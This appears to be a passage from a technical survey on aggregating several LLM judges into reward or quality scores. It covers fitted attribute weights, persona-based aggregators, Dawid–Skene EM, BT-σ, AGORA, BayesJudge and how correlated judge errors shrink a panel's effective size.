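| Judge | Unadapted | Weights, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | Weights, all labels | Fine-tuning, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
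| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

Fitting weights to attribute scores did better than fine-tuning for all four judges with 256 labels per source, but fine-tuning did better for three of them with all the training labels. This would be expected if using only attribute scores reduces the number of labels needed but limits performance when there are many. This isn't quite a comparison of aggregators with reward models, because the fine-tuned models were still judges that give verdicts, and the labels were a mixture of human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers.

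Cao and colleagues also found a reason reweighting works. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons in which both gave a consistent verdict. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all found the same plan more specific. So judges often agree on how two responses differ but weigh the differences differently, which new weights can fix. Agreement on factual accuracy was much lower, at 64%, and reweighting cannot correct the judges' factual mistakes.

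The right weights also vary between datasets. Longer answers tended to win in one source and lose in another, so weights fitted to one group's labels may be wrong for another's. Cao and colleagues tried giving the judge a written rubric with the six most important attributes. For three of the four models, the judge did worse with this rubric than fitted weights did on the same six attributes, and for the fourth it did about equally well.

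The full version takes a lot of compute because it needs 174 judgements for each pair of answers, with the judge considering every attribute once in each order of the answers. A reward model needs one pass over each answer. Chi and colleagues say that prompted judges in general need no training data, but that a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and use less compute.

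### Ten judges and fourteen personas

In a study from October 2025, Sprejer and colleagues fitted an aggregator without human labels. They took 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that also contains GPT-4's ratings. Ten judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 for truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. Llama 3.1 405B then rated each answer from 0 to 10 while imitating one of the 14 personas, picked at random for each answer. The researchers trained the aggregator on 80% of the data to predict the persona's rating from the ten scores, and tested it on the other 20%.

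The target here is a rating of one answer, whereas in the Bradley–Terry setup it is a choice between two, so training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The result is still a function that scores each answer, and a developer could use it to rank answers in the same way.

They tried two kinds of function. The *generalized additive model* draws a separate curve for each judge and adds up the results:

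f(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g₁₀(s₁₀).

Each g is a smooth curve built from 5 to 10 simple pieces, with a penalty that discourages sharp bends. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves can also represent diminishing returns, such as when extra conciseness helps up to a score of 3 and then makes no difference. But each judge's contribution doesn't depend on the other judges' scores, so the model can't learn that conciseness only matters when the answer is true.

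The small neural network can learn such interactions. Its formula is

f(s) = W₂·ReLU(W₁s + b₁) + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step computes between 32 and 128 different weighted sums of the ten scores, and the second step combines those that are positive. This takes between about 400 and 1,500 parameters, which is a lot for 1,600 training examples. The researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting.

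They measured success with R², the share of the variation in ratings that a method accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average rating scores 0.

| Method | What training fits | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | Nothing | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | Nothing | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on the mean | A slope and a constant | 0.544 |
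| Generalized additive model | A curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Neural network | Weights and interactions | 0.578 |

Ten judges clearly did better than one. The network beat the additive model by only 0.003, a difference too small to mean much with 400 test examples, so interactions between judges seem to have mattered little here. The additive model is also easier to inspect.

#### How much of the gain is rescaling

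Sprejer and colleagues describe the learned aggregators as about 15% better than the best simple method, the rescaled mean. More than half of that improvement comes from a better conversion between the two scales. The linear regression in the table takes the same mean of ten scores and fits only a slope and a constant, which raises R² from 0.498 to 0.544. Treating the judges differently adds at most another 0.034.

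An earlier version of the project shows a larger effect of scale. In a July 2025 blog post, Faustino reports an R² of 0.24 for the plain mean of the judges' scores, 0.56 for the additive model and 0.57 for the network. The post's formula for the mean doesn't convert the judges' scores to the personas' scale. By October, R² had barely changed for the learned models but had doubled to 0.498 for the mean, which reduced the network's lead over the mean from 0.33 to 0.08. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one used 10,000 answers, 8 personas and a partly different set of judges, but rescaling is the most likely reason for most of the change.

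A better scale helps predict the actual rating but makes no difference to a preference model, because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two answers scores higher. The rescaled mean and the linear regression would therefore pick the same answer in every pair. Only the last 0.034 could improve those choices, and the study doesn't measure how often any of the methods picks the answer a persona prefers. It also reports no result for a simple weighted sum of the ten scores, so the gain over the mean might come entirely from unequal weights rather than from curves or a network.

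#### Changing and corrupting the labels

The aggregator's input doesn't include which persona rated an answer. If the child persona would rate an answer 9 and the lawyer persona would rate it 4, no function of the judges' scores can predict both. Sprejer and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the source of the labels.

| Labels | R² |
|---|---|
| One random persona per answer | 0.575 |
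| GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback | 0.625 |
| Average of all 14 personas | 0.695 |
| Child persona only (lowest) | 0.442 |
| Student persona only (highest) | 0.693 |

They conclude that the diversity of preferences, rather than the quality of the aggregation, is the main limit on performance, but their results suggest otherwise. If the additive model explains 69.5% of the variation in the personas' average and 57.5% of the variation in individual ratings, then the average accounts for about 0.575/0.695, or 83%, of the variation in individual ratings. Disagreement between personas makes up the other 17%. The model leaves 42.5% of the variation in individual ratings unexplained, so about 25 percentage points must have another cause. Either the ten scores omit something that the personas care about, or the aggregator uses the scores badly.

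The results for single personas fit this reading. A model trained only on the child's ratings doesn't have to fit personas that disagree, yet it still explains less than half of the variation. Sprejer and colleagues think the child may rate less consistently than the student. Another possibility is that the child wants answers to be fun and encouraging, and none of the ten rubrics directly measures that.

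They then corrupted some of the training labels to imitate careless or biased raters. Random noise of around 3 points did little harm, and R² stayed above 0.50 with 30% of the labels affected. Consistent errors did more harm, and R² fell below 0.40 when half the labels came from raters who scored up to 2 points too high or too low, or who squeezed all their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. However, R² doesn't distinguish damage to the order of the answers from damage to the scale alone.

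A third set of tests distorted the judges' scores, making some judges harsher, some more generous, and some less extreme in their scoring. The mean of the ten judges lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned aggregators were fairly stable and the additive model was the most stable. A fitted curve can undo this kind of distortion as long as the aggregator is trained on the distorted scores. A judge whose standards drift after training would be harder to correct for. None of the distortions changed how a judge ranked the answers, so the tests don't cover a judge that begins to prefer worse answers.

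### Why the harmlessness judge had almost no influence

In the additive model, the most important judges were truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency, and the least important were harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth. Sprejer and colleagues call the low ranking of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses. Their concern would be justified if the aggregator had learned to disregard harm, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

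They defined a judge's importance as 1 minus the p-value of its curve. A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong in the data if the judge's score made no difference. It therefore measures the evidence that an effect exists, not the size of the effect. A judge with a tiny effect on every answer can have a p-value of 0.001 and an importance of 0.999, while a judge with a large effect on only a few answers can have a much lower importance.

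Overlap between judges has a similar effect. Each p-value concerns what a judge adds once the model has the other nine scores. An answer with dangerous medical advice would probably also lose points for truthfulness and helpfulness, so the harmlessness score would add less. The ranking was stable across 20 training runs, but those runs varied only the model's settings, so they don't show that the ranking would hold with different data.

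UltraFeedback may also contain few harmful answers. Suppose that 99% of the 1,600 training answers were harmless and got nearly full marks from the harmlessness judge. The lower part of that judge's curve would then depend on 16 answers. One randomly chosen persona rated each answer, so on average about one of the 16 ratings would come from the parent, who cares about safety, and about one from the novelist, who may not. The model could hardly learn from so few ratings how much harm should lower its predicted score.

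Faustino's post on the earlier version of the study plots how the predicted rating changes as one judge's score moves from 0 to 4. These plots do measure the size of each judge's effect. The curves for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style rise steadily, while those for harmlessness, privacy and bias are flat or wavy. So safety scores had little influence on the predictions, at least in that sample. But a model trained on too few examples also tends to produce wavy curves, and the plots don't show whether the sample had too few harmful answers or the personas don't mind harm. Adding answers that are harmful but otherwise good would separate the two explanations.

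Whatever the cause, an aggregator with a flat harmlessness curve will give a high score to clear, accurate and concise instructions for hurting someone. More ratings of ordinary answers won't correct this. Weights that depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, could help if the training data included enough dangerous requests. Faustino suggests the simpler option of putting a fixed rule on top of the learned function. For example, a developer could reject any answer whose harmlessness score is below 2, regardless of its scores from the other nine judges.

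## Bayesian aggregation of judges without human labels

A developer with no human labels can estimate which judges to trust, because accurate judges agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records and shows how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the patient's true response. The method treats the true response as a hidden variable and estimates it together with the error rates. Several models from 2026 do the same for AI judges.

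### From accuracy to a verdict, and back

Suppose three judges compare answers A and B. One picks the better answer 90% of the time and the other two pick it 60% of the time. The most accurate judge votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds that A is better are now 0.144/0.036 = 4, which is a probability of 0.8, even though most of the judges voted for B.

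The calculation is often easier one judge at a time. A vote from a judge with accuracy p multiplies the odds on the option it chose by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for the accurate judge and 1.5 for each of the others, so the odds on A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4. It would take six judges with 60% accuracy, all voting B, to outweigh the accurate judge's vote for A.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is only valid if the judges err independently. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states the condition formally:

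P(judge i says a and judge j says b | truth) = P(judge i says a | truth) × P(judge j says b | truth).

Its example of judges that might come close to this is advisers who haven't communicated with each other. Language models trained on similar text may not come close.

The accuracies themselves can come from how often the judges agree. Two judges agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

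a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

If x = 2p − 1 is a judge's advantage over guessing, this simplifies to 2a_ij − 1 = x_i x_j. In the example, the accurate judge agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the accurate judge, x² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so x = 0.8 and p = 0.9. The same calculation gives p = 0.6 for the others. These estimates require no labels showing which answers were better. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) explains that three judges provide three agreement rates, which is enough to find three unknown error rates.

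However, accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves a more general result, in which each judge can have a different accuracy on each label. The counts of three independent judges' joint votes leave only two solutions, one of which is correct. Choosing between them requires an outside assumption, such as that the judges are usually better than chance.

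The estimates can also require a lot of data. With 100 pairs, the typical sampling error in an agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, but the two weaker judges agree only 2 points more often than they would by chance.

### Error tables and expectation-maximization

A single accuracy can't describe a judge that rarely misses a good answer but often approves a bad one. Dawid and Skene's model therefore gives each judge an *error table*. The entry e_j(k | c) is the probability that judge j says k when the true label is c. The model also has a prevalence π_c, the share of items whose true label is c. If the judges give an item the labels y_1, …, y_J, the probability of those labels is

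Σ_c π_c × e_1(y_1 | c) × … × e_J(y_J | c).

The manual for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes a Bayesian version with the same three parts: a true category for each item, the prevalence, and a table for each annotator. This version also has prior distributions for the unknown quantities, and these priors matter most when there is little data.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model by *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables. Toloka, a data-labelling company, gives the two steps in the documentation for its software library. In full, the procedure is:

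1. Start with a guess at T_i(c), the probability that item i has true label c. The judges' vote shares will do, so votes of A, B and B give A a probability of one third.
2. *M-step*: estimate the tables as if those probabilities were fractional counts. The new e_j(k | c) is the sum of T_i(c) over the items that judge j labelled k, divided by the sum of T_i(c) over all the items. The new π_c is the average of T_i(c).
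3. *E-step*: recalculate each T_i(c) as π_c × e_1(y_i1 | c) × … × e_J(y_iJ | c), and rescale so that the probabilities for each item sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose we apply this to unlimited votes from the three judges above, with one accuracy per judge in place of a full table. The first M-step gives similar accuracies of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70, because vote shares count each judge equally. When the accurate judge votes A and the others vote B, the first E-step gives A a probability of only 0.32. But the accurate judge sides with the majority slightly more often than the others do, and each round increases the difference in estimated accuracy. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", and here A's probability takes eleven rounds to pass one half, when the estimated accuracies are 0.76, 0.64 and 0.64. The estimates then continue towards 0.9,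 0.6 and 0.6.

### BT-σ: a noise scale for each judge

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item separately. When judges compare many answers to the same prompt, the comparisons overlap, and a Bradley–Terry model can use this by giving each answer one score. BT-σ, from *Who can we trust?*, also gives each judge k a noise scale σ_k:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

If two answers' scores differ by 1, a judge with a noise scale of 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with a noise scale of 2 does so with probability 0.62.

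The data are probabilities instead of votes. Each judge must reply "A" or "B", and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each letter, then average over the two orders of presentation. Closed models often hide these probabilities, so the jury has to consist of open-weight models. If judge k prefers i to j with probability p, that comparison adds

p log P_k(i beats j) + (1 − p) log P_k(j beats i)

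to the total that the fit maximises, over all the scores and noise scales together. There are no priors, so BT-σ is a maximum-likelihood method and not strictly Bayesian. With equal noise scales, it would give the same scores as averaging the judges' probabilities and fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the averages.

The noise scale mostly reflects how consistent a judge is. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences, so the fitted noise scale is larger. In tests on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, 1/σ_k had a correlation across judges of 0.90 with the absence of such cycles and 0.72 with agreement with the human ratings. A consistent judge can still disagree with human ratings. For example, a judge that always chose the longer summary would never produce a cycle. The noise scale also depends on confidence, so a judge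 that ranks answers perfectly but always gives probabilities near 50% gets a large noise scale.

The jury had eight models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters each. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Topical-Chat is a set of replies in conversations.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
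|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal trust | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Best single judge, Gemma 2 9B | 0.504 | 0.637 |

Most of the improvement over averaging comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and the noise scales add only 0.011 and 0.014. One judge did as well as the whole jury on SummEval and better on Topical-Chat, but a developer would need human ratings to be sure which judge it was. However, BT-σ slightly outperformed a method that used human ratings to calibrate each judge's probabilities. That method averaged about 0.502 and 0.584.

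Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, independently developed almost the same model. They multiply the score difference by a sensitivity γ_k instead of dividing it by a noise scale, and they mostly score whole language models instead of individual answers. They proved that the comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant shift and a scale factor. A negative scale factor would reverse the ranking, so they require every sensitivity to be positive. If all the judges preferred worse answers, the model would still fit their choices, but its ranking would be reversed.

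Their simulations also show a danger of treating unequal judges as equal. The standard model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' ranking of language models, which gives judges different weights, had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which they present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 0.725, with confidence intervals of about ±0.2, so it is unclear from these data which was better.

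### AGORA: sensitivity and thresholds

Judges that rate one answer at a time may use the scale differently, so a 3 from a harsh judge may mean the same as a 4 from a generous one. *Item response theory*, developed for educational tests, deals with a similar problem. It models each student as having a hidden ability, and describes each question by how hard it is and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Ahn's model, AGORA, replaces students with answers and questions with judges.

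Each answer i has a latent quality θ_i, with a standard normal prior. Each judge j has a sensitivity α_j, which must be positive, and an increasing series of thresholds β_j,k. The probability that judge j gives answer i a rating of at least k is

P(Y_ij ≥ k) = σ(α_j θ_i − β_j,k),

where σ is again the logistic function. The probability of a rating of exactly k is P(Y_ij ≥ k) − P(Y_ij ≥ k + 1).

For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 2 and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 for ratings of at least 2, 3, 4 and 5. It would give an answer with latent quality 0.5 at least a 3 with probability 0.88, at least a 4 with probability 0.50 and a 5 with probability 0.12, so the most likely ratings are 3 and 4. A harsher judge whose thresholds are all 2 higher would most likely give the same answer a 2 or a 3. The model estimates this difference from the ratings and corrects for it. If a judge's sensitivity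 is close to zero, its ratings hardly depend on the answer's quality, so they hardly affect the estimate of quality.

AGORA fits its model with a version of EM. The E-step computes a probability distribution for each answer's quality, and the M-step updates each judge's sensitivity and thresholds. A prior pulls the sensitivities of uninformative judges towards zero. The final score is the mean of the quality distribution, converted back to the rating scale. This is roughly a weighted average of the judges' corrected ratings. Each judge's weight is roughly proportional to its squared sensitivity, α_j², but also depends on how informative the judge is near that answer's quality.

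AGORA has far fewer parameters than Dawid and Skene's error tables. For five judges on a five-point scale, it has 25 parameters, while the tables have 125 cells. With 50 items, 86% of those cells have fewer than five observations. The tables also don't use the order of the ratings, so a judge's rate of mistaking a 5 for a 4 is no more closely related to its rate of mistaking a 5 for a 3 than to its rate of mistaking a 5 for a 1.

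Ahn tested the methods on SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, a set of English-to-German translations with professional quality scores. The five judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. The figures for 50 items are averages over 50 random samples.

| Benchmark | Items | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
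| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA performs best in every row, but the margins are small. On the full sets, it is at most 0.010 ahead of Dawid–Skene and at most 0.035 ahead of the plain mean. Its lead over Dawid–Skene is larger with 50 items, at 0.010 to 0.021, as expected from the parameter counts. CARE, a method designed to separate quality from other influences the judges share, falls between the mean and AGORA on all three full sets.

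The gain also depends on which judges are in the pool. Ahn deliberately chose five judges of very different kinds. In 30 random pools of five, AGORA's average lead over the mean was never more than 0.010, and on 50 WMT22 items it was zero. Trust weights seem most useful for protecting against judges that turn out to be useless. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the mean's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, but AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

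On WMT22, part of AGORA's measured gain over the mean may come from ties. AGORA ordered 64.7% of translation pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% for the mean. But the mean of five whole-number ratings often gives two translations the same score, while AGORA's estimates rarely tie. On Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, AGORA scored 0.3419 and the mean scored 0.3418.

Choosing better judges can matter more than weighting them. The model gemma-4-31B, which was not in the main pool, scored 0.566 on SummEval alone, ahead of AGORA's 0.556. A plain mean of all 14 judges that Ahn tested scored 0.572. Finding the strongest judge normally takes human ratings, although AGORA's sensitivities give some indication, since their squares correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with the judges' agreement with people. Pooling still helps when the judges are good. With the five best judges, chosen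 using a separate set of human ratings, AGORA beat the best of them by 0.015 to 0.046.

### BayesJudge: human errors and position bias

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combine people and AI judges in one model. It does use human labels, but as noisy evidence and not as the correct answers. Each pair of answers has a preference strength θ, which is positive if A is better, and a tie parameter τ. The probabilities of the three possible verdicts are

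P(A) = e^θ/Z, P(tie) = e^τ/Z, P(B) = e^(−θ)/Z, where Z = e^θ + e^τ + e^(−θ).

This is Davidson's tie model with a separate tie parameter for each pair. Each rater has a 3 × 3 error table, as in Dawid and Skene's model. If C_r(k, l) is the probability that rater r gives label l when the underlying verdict is k, the probability that rater r gives label l is Σ_k P(k) C_r(k, l). In a simulation, the researchers added a rater who answered A every time. This rater's estimated table had the same row for every verdict, so the rater's labels contained no information about the verdict, and the estimates for the answers barely changed.

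The model describes an AI judge with a position bias β instead of a table. A positive β means the judge favours whichever answer comes first, so the model replaces θ with θ + β when A comes first and with θ − β when B comes first. The model updates its estimates as new comparisons arrive.

#### Why forced choices can't reveal ties

Suppose the interface has no tie button, and 60% of the recorded choices favour A. There may be no real ties. But 30% of verdicts could equally favour A, 20% favour B and 50% be ties that the data leave out. In general, if q is A's share of the recorded choices and u is any tie rate below 1, the probabilities

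P(A) = (1 − u)q, P(tie) = u, P(B) = (1 − u)(1 − q)

always give A a share of (1 − u)q / ((1 − u)q + (1 − u)(1 − q)) = q. More forced choices therefore can't reveal the tie rate. Zhang and colleagues show that the same problem arises if people who see a tie pick an answer at random. In their simulation, the error in the tie parameter stayed about ten times as high without a tie option as with one.

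#### Why both orders are needed

The log-odds of A against B are the logarithm of P(A)/P(B). When A comes first,

ℓ_AB = log(e^(θ+β) / e^(−θ−β)) = 2θ + 2β.

When B comes first,

ℓ_BA = log(e^(θ−β) / e^(−θ+β)) = 2θ − 2β.

The tie parameter cancels out of both. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

θ = (ℓ_AB + ℓ_BA)/4 and β = (ℓ_AB − ℓ_BA)/4.

Leaving ties aside, suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are about 1.4 and −0.6, so θ is 0.2 and β is 0.5. Without the position bias, the judge would pick A about 60% of the time. If the developer always showed A first, they could estimate only the sum, θ + β = 0.7, and couldn't tell how much of it came from a preference for A and how much from position bias.

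Judges usually return a verdict rather than a probability, so in practice β is estimated from many pairs. The estimate can still be inaccurate. In the simulation, BayesJudge estimated a bias of 1.40 for a judge whose true bias was 2.0. This is 30% too low, although Zhang and colleagues call it consistent with the design.

The estimated position biases of real judges varied widely on 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval. They were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative numbers mean a preference for the second summary. Shown each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for only one.

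#### Experts, crowd workers and the consensus

Three experts and five crowd workers rated the summaries. To test the combined model, the researchers hid one person's labels and predicted them from everyone else's, using GPT-4o-mini as the AI judge. The table gives the percentage of labels that BayesJudge predicted correctly.

| Evidence | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people and the AI judge | 65.3 | 42.3 |
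| AI judge only | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| Other people only | 43.7 | 68.9 |

Adding the AI judge made the model much better at predicting experts' labels and much worse at predicting crowd workers' labels. Across all eight people, average accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. These changes occurred because the AI judge altered the model's estimates of each person's reliability. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the hidden labels from other people's labels alone, but used the error tables from training with the AI judge, accuracy rose to 67.0% for experts and fell to 43.3% for crowd workers, close to the full model's results.

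The researchers accept this as a drawback of not letting the larger group decide the consensus. That is reasonable if the experts are the right people to follow, but nothing in the model shows that they are. GPT-4o-mini tended to agree with the experts, and its votes moved the consensus towards the experts' judgments.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BayesJudge on 303 comparisons from MT-Bench, where it predicted 71.3% of the hidden labels, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative. The test set had only about 61 comparisons with two labels each, so the difference is about five labels.

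### Scores for a fixed set of answers

BT-σ and AGORA estimate scores for answers that judges have evaluated, while a reward model can score any new text. BT-σ fits a separate score for each answer instead of computing it from the text, so scoring another answer requires judges to compare it with existing ones. AGORA makes this easier, since a developer can keep the fitted sensitivities and thresholds and estimate a new answer's quality from its ratings, but the judges still have to rate it first.

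Pooling judges' comparisons can take much more computation than scoring with a reward model. In the BT-σ experiments, each judge compared all 16 summaries of an article in both orders, which takes 240 prompts. With eight judges, that is 1,920 prompts per article for each quality, such as coherence. An ordinary reward model would need 16 passes to score the same summaries. For reinforcement learning, a developer could use the pooled scores as simulated preference labels for a large set of answers, then train a reward model on those labels.

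Bayesian aggregators can estimate how uncertain their verdicts are, which an ordinary reward model's single score doesn't show. On SummEval, the uncertainty in BayesJudge's verdicts had a 0.40 correlation with disagreement among the human raters, so a developer could use that uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to people.

### What the latent quality measures

AGORA estimates θ without human ratings, choosing the one number per answer that best explains the pattern in the judges' ratings. If the ratings rise and fall together mainly because the judges respond to fluency, θ will measure fluency. A judge that rated only factual accuracy would then seem insensitive to quality and get little weight, even if accuracy is what people care about. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that their judges' sensitivities are relative to the ranking the model has learned and "not ... a measure of objective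 correctness".

So the latent quality equals human preference only if the judges' common standard is the one people use. The correlations with human ratings suggest this is partly true for summaries, conversations and translations. But finding this out required human ratings, and high agreement between judges on a new task would not show that their standard matches people's on that task.

Even when the judges reflect people's views, their combined output may not be the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, which is what a Bradley–Terry model represents. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats disagreement as error. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and ten judges each reproduce the view of a randomly chosen person. Seven vote A and three vote B. If the model has learned that each judge is right 70% of the time, the odds on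 A are (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30. This gives a probability of 0.97 that A is the true label, although only 70% of people prefer A. A reward model trained on the 0.97 as if it were a preference rate would learn a score difference of 3.4, whereas people's choices imply 0.85.

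## When judges share the same errors

Dawid and Skene's model, BT-σ and AGORA all assume *conditional independence*, meaning that judges err independently once the true label or quality is fixed. Judges violate this assumption when they tend to be wrong about the same answers. Frequent agreement alone doesn't violate it, because two good judges will usually both be right.

Suppose three judges with an accuracy of 0.7 vote for answer B, and one judge with an accuracy of 0.8 votes for answer A. If all four err independently, the odds that B is better are (0.7/0.3)³ / (0.8/0.2) = 3.2, a probability of 0.76. But if the three judges are copies of one model and always vote alike, they count as one vote. The odds that B is better are then (0.7/0.3) / (0.8/0.2) = 0.58, so A is better with a probability of 0.63.

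That calculation uses the correct accuracies. The result is worse when an aggregator has no labels and must estimate them from agreement rates. The copies always agree with each other and agree with the fourth judge 62% of the time. Under the formula for independent judges, those rates imply an accuracy of 1.0 for the copies and 0.62 for the fourth judge, so the aggregator would treat the weaker model as infallible.

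### How many judges a panel is worth

Most judges are neither copies nor independent. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. Count each judge's error as 1 and each correct vote as 0, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If each judge's error has variance v, the average error of K independent judges has variance v/K. With correlated errors, the variance is v(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

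n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Eight judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 8/3.8, or about two, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The vote's accuracy also depends on how accurate the judges are and on the pattern of their errors.

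### Measured error correlations

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

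In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might converge on them too. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, partly compared AI judges with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The models' majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best model's 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, it would have matched on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one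 such item, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Across this dataset and two similar ones, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while panels of ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. People also share errors on hard items, but apparently fewer than the models do.

The pattern also holds when judges choose between two answers. The table includes results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues on RewardBench, and from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for products sold online.

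| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models, Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same 9 models, Kohli | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt, *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

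Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *SynthAVE* reports a larger family effect, 0.53 against 0.34, so in that study a new model family helped more than a new prompt.

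Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. A panel of six leading and five small models was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety, the larger panel was right on 71.3% of pairs and the three-model panel on 68.0%. The three leading models were much less accurate on that dataset, so the small models had a smaller accuracy gap to make up for.

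Panels can still be useful when their judges share errors. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, even though its 21 judges were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset.

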